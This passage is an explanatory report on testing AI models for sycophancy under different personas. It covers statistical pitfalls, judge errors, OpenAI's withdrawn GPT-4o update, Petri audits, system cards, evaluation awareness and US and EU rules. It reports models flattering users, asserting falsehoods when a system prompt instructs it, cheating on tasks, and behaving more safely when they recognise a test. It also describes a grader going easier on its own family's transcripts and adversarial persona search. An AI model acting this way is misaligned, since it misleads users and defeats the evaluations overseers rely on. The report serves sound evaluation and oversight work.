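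A company that sells characters should first test the ones it sells, weighted by popularity. Those are the characters its customers talk to in ordinary use, and the evidence from character sites gives no reason to assume that vulnerable ones are rare. Searching for more vulnerable personas is still worthwhile for any product where a single failure could be catastrophic.

Testing every combination of 25 assistant personas, nine user profiles and 380 requests would require judging 85,500 single-turn answers for each model. Testing three personas that a company ships, with the same user profiles and requests, would require judging 10,260. The smaller test is the better first step for most companies if it includes some longer conversations.

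A laboratory could also find out how well persona tests predict behaviour in ordinary use. Before release, it could measure failure rates under a sample of its customers' real system prompts, which look less like tests to a model, and publish a forecast for each type of persona. After release, it could compare those forecasts with failures in live traffic and check whether the personas that did worst in testing also did worst with customers.

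## Can the worst persona be found and measured reliably?

A tester can measure a model's failure rate under one persona as precisely as the budget allows, but no test can show that a worse persona doesn't exist. The search may miss the worst persona, which makes the reported worst-case rate too low. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be partly due to luck, which makes the rate too high. These errors won't reliably cancel out, because the first depends on which personas the tester tried and the second mostly on how many questions or requests the model answered under each one.

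### Why the highest score is too high

Statisticians call the second error the winner's curse. Even if each score is right on average, picking the largest favours scores that chance has raised, so the highest measured score is, on average, at least as high as the true maximum, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains for randomised experiments.

The sycophancy figures from Zhang and colleagues show how large the error can be. With no persona, Nova Lite accepted 30% of 20 false claims, and under the five Big Five personas it accepted 35% to 50%. Suppose that the personas had no effect and all six conditions had a true rate of 30%, with independent items. The chance that one condition accepts nine claims or fewer is 0.952, so:

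chance that all six accept nine or fewer = 0.952⁶ ≈ 0.745

chance that at least one accepts ten or more = 1 − 0.745 ≈ 0.255

About one in four such studies would therefore report a persona with a rate of 50% or more. Repeating the calculation for every possible highest score gives an average highest score of 8.64 out of 20, or 43%.

A shared rate of 41%, the average of the six conditions, fits all six results well, while a shared rate of 30% fits poorly. If every condition had a true rate of 41%, the highest of the six scores would average about 55%, more than the 50% observed. The data therefore give little reason to single out the extraverted persona as the worst.

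Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the fact that all five personas raised sycophancy. In the April version of their paper, they put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but all five use the same no-persona score. If the six conditions were equally sycophantic, each would be equally likely to score lowest, so the no-persona condition would have the single lowest score in up to one study in six.

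Using the same 20 claims in every condition reduces the winner's curse. A model accepts some claims whatever its persona, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, and chance creates smaller differences between them. If the scores of any two conditions correlated at 0.5, the highest of six would average about 39%, instead of 43% if they were independent. The correlation was probably much stronger for Claude Sonnet, which accepted three claims in each of six conditions and four in the seventh. Its scores would normally have varied far more if each condition had used a separate sample of 20 claims. However, if the 20 shared claims happen to be unusually hard, every score is too high, including the default.

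The next table gives the average highest score when every persona has a true rate of 30% and the items are independent.

| Personas | Items per persona | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 43% |
| 25 | 20 | 51% |
| 25 | 380 | 35% |
| 275 | 4,950 | 32% |

The last two rows match the sizes of the studies by Li and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, so luck is a much smaller problem for those studies.

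### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The remedy is to split the items into two sets. The tester uses the first set to choose the worst persona, runs that persona on the second set, and reports only the second score, with an interval. If a persona fails on 50 of the first 100 claims and on 42 of 100 new ones, the tester would report 42%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 52%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used this kind of split to measure the winner's curse in leaderboards, where it inflates the top model's score. They randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. The top model's score on the half used to choose it differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.38 points. A statistical correction that repeatedly resamples the tasks and re-ranks the models cut the error to 0.73 points.

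With the correction, the tester doesn't need to set items aside, but it can overcorrect when the true differences are about as small as the noise, as differences between personas may well be. The correction was largest, at 3.07 and 3.86 points, on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which studied scores reported after tuning, found that the winning score was consistently too high. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct this, because it only adds a margin on either side of that score.

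The tuning and test questions also have to be kept separate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* chose its steering strengths on one half of the questions and tested them on the other. But it set each strength using several splits, so 12% to 15% of the test questions in each split were also in another split's tuning half. Nobody has measured how much this affected the results.

Using one round of testing to choose the worst persona and a second to score it can make the worst-case figure too low. The second round gives a fair estimate for the chosen persona, but a noisy first round may choose the wrong one. If the true worst persona fails on 50% of items and the chosen one fails on 40%, the test will report about 40%. It is safer to carry the worst three or four personas into the second round and widen each confidence interval to account for the number carried forward.

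The report could then name a group of worst personas. Xu and colleagues group models in the same way. They could not separate the top 13 of 173 entries on a well-known coding benchmark.

### How many items a test needs

To detect a rise from 30% to 50%, a test needs about 93 items per condition. This assumes separate items for the two conditions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise:

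n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

Here 0.4 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two risks. A tester who compares five personas with the default should use a stricter threshold for each comparison, which raises the number of items needed to about 139. With 20 items, a test would detect a real rise of this size at most about a quarter of the time.

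Testers need fewer items if they use the same ones in both conditions and compare the answers item by item. If a persona changes the answers to 25% of the items from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 57 items are enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested their differences as if the items were separate. They report p-values of 0.17 for the extraverted persona's rise and 0.046 for the sceptic's improvement. Both are one-sided, so they count only changes in the expected direction. The two-sided values are about 0.33 and 0.09, so even the largest change in the study is not significant at the usual 5% level. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 items are too few for individual comparisons.

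Small samples also weaken the proposed guarantee of 85% truthfulness. Claude Sonnet failed on three of 20 questions under most personas, which is exactly the 15% limit, but the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 5% to 36%. To promise a maximum failure rate, a company needs the upper end of the interval to fall below that rate for every persona.

The number of answers collected per item matters too. A model that gives in on 20% of attempts at every question will usually hold firm, so a test that records only its most likely answer reports 0%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected 20 answers per item. Shah and colleagues recorded only the most likely answer, so characters that gave in occasionally may have looked firmer than they were. Repeated answers don't replace new items, though, because they don't show how the model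 handles other questions.

### Floor range or worst rise

Zhang and colleagues define the floor range as the highest failure rate minus the lowest, so a persona that makes the model fail less often can widen the range and count as a weakness. The sceptic persona has this effect on Nova Lite, whose range would fall from 45 points to 20 without it.

A better measure of the harm that personas do compares each one with the default assistant:

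worst rise = largest of S(m,p1), ..., S(m,pn) − S(m,p0)

If the worst rise is negative, every persona tried was safer than the default.

| Measure | Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 30% | 15% |
| Worst-case rate | 50% | 20% |
| Floor range | 45 points | 5 points |
| Floor range without the sceptic | 20 points | 5 points |
| Worst rise | 20 points | 5 points |

The two measures agree for Claude, which the sceptic did not improve. Neither replaces the default and worst-case rates.

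Noise affects the floor range more than the worst-case rate, because the range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and noise affects both. If all seven conditions had a true rate of 30%, with 20 independent items each, the range would average about 28 points. Almost every model whose personas made no difference would then fail the proposed 10-point limit. Even with 150 items per condition, the range would average about 10 points. Noise also inflates the worst rise, which would average about 12 points with five personas and 20 items even if nothing had changed. The worst rise therefore also needs a second set of items.

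A measure from Huang and colleagues has a similar flaw. They give a model the same situation in eight versions, some with a social cue such as distress or a request for reassurance, and calculate how often two versions get different verdicts. If one cue makes the model sycophantic and the other seven versions don't, 7 of the 28 pairs differ, for a score of 0.25. The score is also 0.25 if the model is sycophantic in seven versions and an instruction to judge independently prevents it in the eighth. They separately report the change from the neutral version for particular cues, which distinguishes the two cases.

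### What a search can miss

Testers choose personas in three main ways: from a fixed list, from a grid of traits, or by adaptive search, in which a program proposes new personas as the test proceeds.

Testing with a fixed list of personas is easy to repeat and lets two developers compare results, but the list contains only the personas somebody thought of. A developer can also train a model on a public list until the model passes with every persona on it.

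Grids cover traits more evenly, but setting each Big Five trait to low, moderate or high gives 243 combinations. With 380 requests each, a tester would have to judge 92,340 answers. Li and colleagues tested 25 profiles, and some combinations of traits behaved very differently from the single traits. Even the full grid would leave out a character's job, goals and relationship to the user, and the tester would have to repeat the whole test for each way of setting the persona.

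Sensitivity to wording adds to the problem. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested requests with the same meaning but different wording. Llama-2-70B-chat's performance differed by 45 points between the best and worst wordings, and the researchers found no easy way to identify the worst wording in advance. If personas are similarly sensitive, results from one description of an agreeable character can't represent all descriptions of that character.

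Adaptive search can find characters that nobody listed, but only those that score well on the measure it uses. One search for personas that lower refusals missed a persona that produced more harmful answers. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a model invents a persona for each harmful request, and a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how well the persona suits that request. The new persona replaces the old one if it scores at least as high. These personas represent the attacker, but the same design could search for assistant characters.

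Attacks written with the help of personas succeeded more often than the baseline method, and how much more often depended on the type of persona. But the judge chooses a persona because it seems suitable, before it has been tested. The worst steered persona Li and colleagues found on Llama was a kind, conscientious assistant, which such a search would be unlikely to pick for a violent request.

A clean result therefore covers only the personas tried, unless the tester drew them at random from a known population. Suppose a company draws 100 system prompts at random from those its customers use, and the model passes under all of them. The company can be 95% confident that the model would fail the same test under no more than about 3% of its customers' prompts. It could not conclude this from 100 personas that the tester wrote. The number of test items also limits what a pass means, because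 a persona with no failures in 20 items could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

Random sampling can also bound failures of a kind nobody has seen yet. The classical Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / sessions tested

If 3,000 sessions reveal 30 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares this estimate with its own method by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a pool of 4,961 coding sessions, where the true chance is known. It distinguishes a bound that holds at one moment fixed in advance from a bound that holds throughout testing, which a developer needs if it checks the results every day and stops when they look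 good.

These bounds apply only to future sessions like the ones sampled. An attacker can choose a persona deliberately, so a developer still needs adaptive search for the most serious harms. Jones and colleagues similarly note that forecasting from samples and deliberately searching for rare behaviour rest on different assumptions, and they suggest weighing one against the other when deciding on a release.

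### Mistakes in scoring

Searching for the persona with the worst score also selects for scoring mistakes. If a judge misreads sarcasm, a sarcastic persona may be rated worst even though its answers are fine. Using the same judge to score a second set of test items won't correct this, so people need to read a sample of answers from the worst-scoring personas.

Keyword scripts often misclassify answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested a Qwen model on 16 true and false claims. The script marked 12 answers correct for the unsteered model, but only nine when the model was steered with a purpose-built anti-sycophancy vector. An AI reviewer read the answers and marked all 16 correct in both conditions. The script had classed an explicit agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging, and it had counted correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained the words "As an AI". The AI review was also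 imperfect, because the reviewer knew which condition each answer came from and 99 of the 144 saved excerpts reached the length limit.

Shah and colleagues required set phrases so that a script could classify replies more easily, but the script drops any reply it can't classify. If some characters ignore the required format more often than others, their scores are based on an unrepresentative set of replies. The paper refers to an appendix for a check against human labels, but the appendix gives only the scoring rules.

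Model judges do better, and some agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Gupta and colleagues' study, four people labelled 48 answers. The judge's kappa with the majority label was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of people. The sycophancy judge used by Pulipaka and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.75 on one set of human labels but 0.63 on a held-out set, so the held-out figure is safer to quote.

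A judge may also err mostly in one direction, by passing answers that should fail. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two model judges to score AI tutors. The researchers reviewed the 530 cases where the judges disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 100 cases where the judges had agreed, and changed ten from a pass to sycophantic. A developer that counted only the answers both judges called sycophantic would have missed hundreds of failures.

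The test's wording can matter more than the persona. Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval, a benchmark in which a user objects to the model's answer, sometimes naming an alternative. Models followed the user 14 to 50 points more often when the objection named one, and the upper end of that range is far larger than any persona effect Zhang and colleagues found. On the same items, moving the answer-format instruction from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19.0 points for one model and lowered it by 7.8 for another. Two developers can compare worst-case rates only if they use the same template, and even then a different template might rank their models differently.

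### Counting wrongful disagreement

To penalise a model that contradicts everybody, a test needs true claims as well as false ones, and it should report two rates:

wrongful agreement = false claims accepted / all false claims

wrongful disagreement = true claims rejected / all true claims

Suppose a test has 100 true claims and 100 false ones. One persona accepts five false claims and rejects two true ones, while another accepts no false claims and rejects 40 true ones. If the test had only the false claims, the second persona would score better, even though it is useless as an adviser.

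Reducing sycophancy can also make a model agree less with true claims. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered a small Llama model away from agreement and tested both sides of 25 topics. On topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% or 20% depending on the calculation. Testing only false claims would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

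Testing both sides also helps with opinions. Buchan's model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and disagreed about as often with the reverse, which suggests a stable preference rather than sycophancy. Buchan measures sycophancy by the lower of the two agreement rates, so a model with a stable preference scores low.

A model also has to revise its answers when given good reason to. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four open models abandoned a right answer under mere pressure, and how often they corrected a wrong one when given evidence. In one case, after Llama 3.1 8B was trained to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, it abandoned right answers 33 points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 49 to 54 points less often. Training for both goals together reduced the conflict but didn't remove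 it.

Even before training, all four models corrected themselves less often when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. A persona test should therefore include users who give correct information themselves, because a sceptical character might treat them worst. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes a test of this kind, in which a hesitant user offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong. Three older models trained with the paper's method accepted between 65% and 80% of these corrections.

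The persona that wrongly agrees with users the most will often differ from the one that wrongly disagrees the most, so a tester has to search for each separately. A developer could then set a limit for each error rate and require every persona to stay within both. For claims that are not obviously true or false, the tester can get labels from the method that checks a user's claim before grading the answer.

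## What developers test before release and what authorities ask for

Developers test assistants under many different system prompts, and some publish sycophancy scores, but none appears to publish results for the persona under which its model behaved worst. The best-documented public tool, Petri, can assign any character to a model, but its published results are averages over scenarios. US state attorneys general have asked for sycophancy tests before release. The main European and US rules leave the choice of personas to the developer.

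### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

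OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the failure to several changes that had each looked helpful when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could stop a launch were mostly about malicious users. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before launch said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company later called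 this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to the process and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It also said it would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

This failure was in the default assistant, so a decent sycophancy test of the default would probably have caught it without a search for bad personas. The episode is still relevant to companies that sell characters. If they test a companion by asking customers whether they like it, the companion can pass by flattering them, as OpenAI's model did.

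OpenAI also wrote in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That is a reasonable argument for offering several personalities, but each one then needs its own test.

### How Petri tests a model

Petri automates much of the work of the expert testers whom OpenAI overruled. Anthropic describes a test in three steps:

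1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of the situation and behaviour to explore.
2. An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation with the model under test. It can write that model's system prompt, play the user over many turns and invent the results of any tools the model tries to use. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, or supply the first words of the model's reply.
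3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of several behaviours, including sycophancy, encouragement of a user's delusions and cooperation with harmful requests.

Petri already looks for bad cases one conversation at a time, and researchers can then read the most worrying transcripts. A worst-case persona test would also have to run the same scenarios under different characters and compare the results.

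In the first published comparison, from October 2025, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and reported mean scores. For sycophancy, the highest means were just under 0.04, for Claude Opus 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the lowest was about 0.007, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the scenarios were about something other than sycophancy, which helps explain the low means. A mean of 0.036 could come from a model that scored 1 in four scenarios and 0 in the other 107, or from one that was very slightly sycophantic in all of them.

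Anthropic used Petri for a more controlled experiment on whistleblowing, where a model reports its own organisation's wrongdoing without being asked to. The researchers took one scenario and removed one feature at a time. The results depended heavily on how much freedom to act the system prompt gave the model. For example, GPT-5's mean score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 when they took that freedom away. A tester could use the same design for personas by keeping the scenario and the user fixed, changing only the character in the system prompt, and attributing any difference in sycophancy to the character.

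Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran every scenario on every tested model, which gave 362 transcripts per model. Three judge models from different companies scored each transcript. Using several judges matters because a judge can favour models from its own family. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

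The published results were again averages, now with 95% confidence intervals. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios could bring out the behaviour. A regulator therefore could not sensibly set a limit of, say, 0.05 for sycophancy, because adding unrelated scenarios would help a model pass.

The third version of Petri separates the auditor from the model under test, so a tester can change either without rebuilding the other. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a second open tool that examines one chosen behaviour in much more depth. A company could use Petri to find that a character flatters users and Bloom to find out when it does so. The two tools and the add-on that uses a product's real system prompt provide most of what a persona test needs, but there is still no agreed set of characters or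 rule for reporting the results.

### What the Claude system cards report

A system card is the document in which a developer describes, at release, how it tested a model. Anthropic's cards treat several of the relevant behaviours separately. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has sections on harmful system prompts, sycophancy and persona traits related to alignment. Anthropic divided the section on harmful system prompts into helping with direct misuse and helping to deceive users.

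The broadest test in these cards is an automated audit that works much like Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, describes the version Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That audit had about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions per model, and a judge scored roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The investigator model could set the system prompt and also prompt the model being tested to write as someone other than the assistant.

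This varies the system prompt a great deal, but the scenario changes along with it. If a model flatters a grieving user while playing a companion and corrects an engineer while playing a code reviewer, the tester can't tell whether the persona, the user or the subject made the difference. Two sessions per scenario are also too few to try many personas. Running every scenario once under 25 personas would take 28,750 sessions. A more practical design would pick 100 scenarios in which sycophancy is plausible and run each once under the 25 personas, for 2,500 sessions, slightly more than the audit already uses.

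The card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows why the behaviours need separate scores. Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, resists misuse better overall and invents fewer facts. But it is also slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefilling, and it gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging. A model can therefore become less sycophantic as a default assistant while becoming easier to misdirect through system prompts, which are used to set personas. The increase in discouraging replies is a reason to count wrongful disagreement as well as wrongful agreement.

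Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, though Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. A company that builds a product on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that it gets this improvement.

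In the other, less favourable result, Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models did with instructions in system prompts to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. A sales persona could easily contain such an instruction. Whether customers hear the truth would then depend on the model's judgement of harm, and a test of the default assistant would not show how good that judgement is.

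Later models did well in the audit overall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to that date across thousands of simulated scenarios. It also says the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 matched or improved on Sonnet 5 on most measures.

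A model can score well overall and still do poorly on some tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests, which were run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work in those tests, so it may have refused fewer malicious requests partly because it refuses less in general.

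Anthropic has been open about what its audit can miss. It had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Fable 5.1 alignment assessment with internal discussions. According to the model's review, the draft's list of blind spots omitted the limited coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of test conversations could describe them well.

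That is true of behaviour that is rare under every persona, but not of failures that are rare only because their persona is rare. A persona search finds failures of this kind that a broad audit would miss. If a persona fails half the time but appears in one conversation in a thousand, a tester would expect about one such failure in a random sample of 2,300 conversations. A tester who assigns the persona deliberately would expect ten failures in 20 conversations.

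### Personalities at other companies

OpenAI has tested selectable personalities before release at least once. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered ChatGPT users four optional personalities, including a sarcastic "Cynic" and a supportive "Listener", and said that all four met its internal standard for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card gave sycophancy scores for the models but not for each personality. Outsiders could not tell from this which personality came closest to failing or what the standard was.

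xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, reported a sycophancy rate for the model with and without reasoning, and both rates were higher than Grok 4's. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, compared the model with its predecessor on content safety, tone and unjustified refusals, without a separate figure for sycophancy. These companies have since replaced all of these models. The three documents do show how little the developers had agreed on what to report half a year after the GPT-4o withdrawal, even for a default assistant.

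### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises that someone is testing it. This recognition can make the model look safer than it is, and an odd persona can itself reveal the test to the model.

Petri's developers distinguish two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from the surroundings, such as a simulated user who writes like a machine or a tool that returns inconsistent results. A tester can usually fix these. Others come from the task itself, such as a system prompt that gives the model unusual authority. Removing these would change what the test measures. An extreme persona, such as a cult leader, is a clue of the second kind. A tester can make the leader's followers more believable, but replacing the leader with an ordinary character would make it a different test.

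For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tried two ways to make models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. It rewrote the scenarios to add realistic detail, and it used a classifier to check each of the auditor's moves and trigger a new version of any that seemed implausible. On Claude models, the two together cut the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the rewriting alone. These reductions are relative, so a 47.3% cut would lower a rate of 30% to about 16%.

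These figures include only cases where the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that unspoken awareness fell too but had no firm evidence of how much. Greater realism also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, so fewer failures in a realistic test can mean that the test has become less demanding.

More recent cards report checks of the model's internals for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method and results in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made.

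| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The choice in question might be a minor one, and the model might have made it more or less cautiously, so it would be wrong to conclude that 43% of the audit's verdicts are unreliable. cheema objects, fairly, that the card gives readers little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so they can't tell how far to discount the good scores. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic did report higher awareness with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

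In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

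peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured cheating on a task, not flattery. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding problem from an ordinary benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, so it hadn't simply become honest. The result still matters for persona tests because it came from one plain sentence. If a model changes this much when told about a test, a developer needs to know whether an odd character has a similar effect.

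Awareness could even change which persona looks worst. Suppose that a model fails 10% of the time whenever it recognises a test. With real customers it fails 40% of the time as a cult leader and 25% of the time as a shop assistant. If it recognises 80% of the cult-leader tests and 20% of the shop-assistant tests, the measured rates are:

cult leader = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

shop assistant = 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%

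The tester would identify the wrong persona as the most vulnerable, and adding test items would reduce random variation in the results without correcting the error. A developer could guard against this by reporting, alongside each persona's failure rate, how often the model recognized that it was being tested.

There is also a way to estimate the effect directly. In an earlier system card, Anthropic describes rerunning its audits and its tests of deception and sycophancy while inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The difference between the two sets of results is an estimate of how much awareness was helping:

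effect of awareness = failure rate with awareness inhibited − ordinary failure rate

Steering a model in any direction can weaken its refusals, so the tester should also steer it in random directions at the same strength and subtract the effect of the random steering.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both problems among the limits of its argument that the company's models are safe. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and there may be misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An untested persona is one such context.

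### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the maker of Replika. They were worried about chatbots that flatter users or confirm their delusions, and cited reports of deaths and other serious harm. They asked each company to test its models for such answers before release, and to let independent auditors evaluate the models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful answers, much as companies do after a data breach.

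The letter asked for commitments by mid-January 2026. It is not a law, but attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law in their states, and the letter warned that some chatbot answers might already be illegal. It did not specify which characters, system prompts or kinds of user the tests should cover, so a company could meet the request as written by testing only its default assistant.

Within days of the state officials' letter asking companies for more tests, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many state rules, but not child-safety protections.

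Some outside testing of the kind the letter described has since taken place, though nothing indicates that the letter prompted it. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published a study of how models treat simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The study tested 77 versions of models from several developers in more than 50,000 conversations, about 650 for each version. Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek support for these problems.

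OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the developer interfaces that most evaluators test. An app has its own system prompt and other safeguards, so results from testing the model without them may not reflect how the app behaves for the public.

Newer models had become much better at responding to users in obvious crisis, but they still had trouble with more ambiguous cases, including creative writing and role-play about suicide. This matters for persona tests because a test that only sent distressed messages to the default assistant would have found mostly good responses.

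### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a persona test. Since August 2025, it has obliged developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to assessing four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

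Under the code, evaluators should also try hard to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour, using techniques such as prompt engineering and fine-tuning, and take account of how people will use the model. A search for personas that weaken refusals of weapons requests would fit that description well, but a search for personas that overpraise a user's business plan probably would not, unless the flattery amounted to large-scale manipulation. The code does not list personas to try or call for a score under the worst one.

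California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on the risks of new models. It targets catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, so it does not cover ordinary sycophancy. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both this act and the European code, which suggests that a requirement in either place could change how a developer tests its models everywhere.

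California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots cover the products in which characters matter most, but neither requires a company to compare its characters before release. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion services to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for signs of suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

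The GUARD Act, as U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies check users' ages. If a company can keep minors out, the bill would leave the safety of each character it offers to adults largely untested.

The companion laws could support a persona test without much change. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report to the state each year on how they handle conversations about suicide, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. A company with thousands of characters can't honestly describe how it handles these conversations if it has tested only one character. If the state asked for results from the most popular characters and the worst one found, companies would have to run the comparison that their release documents now leave out.
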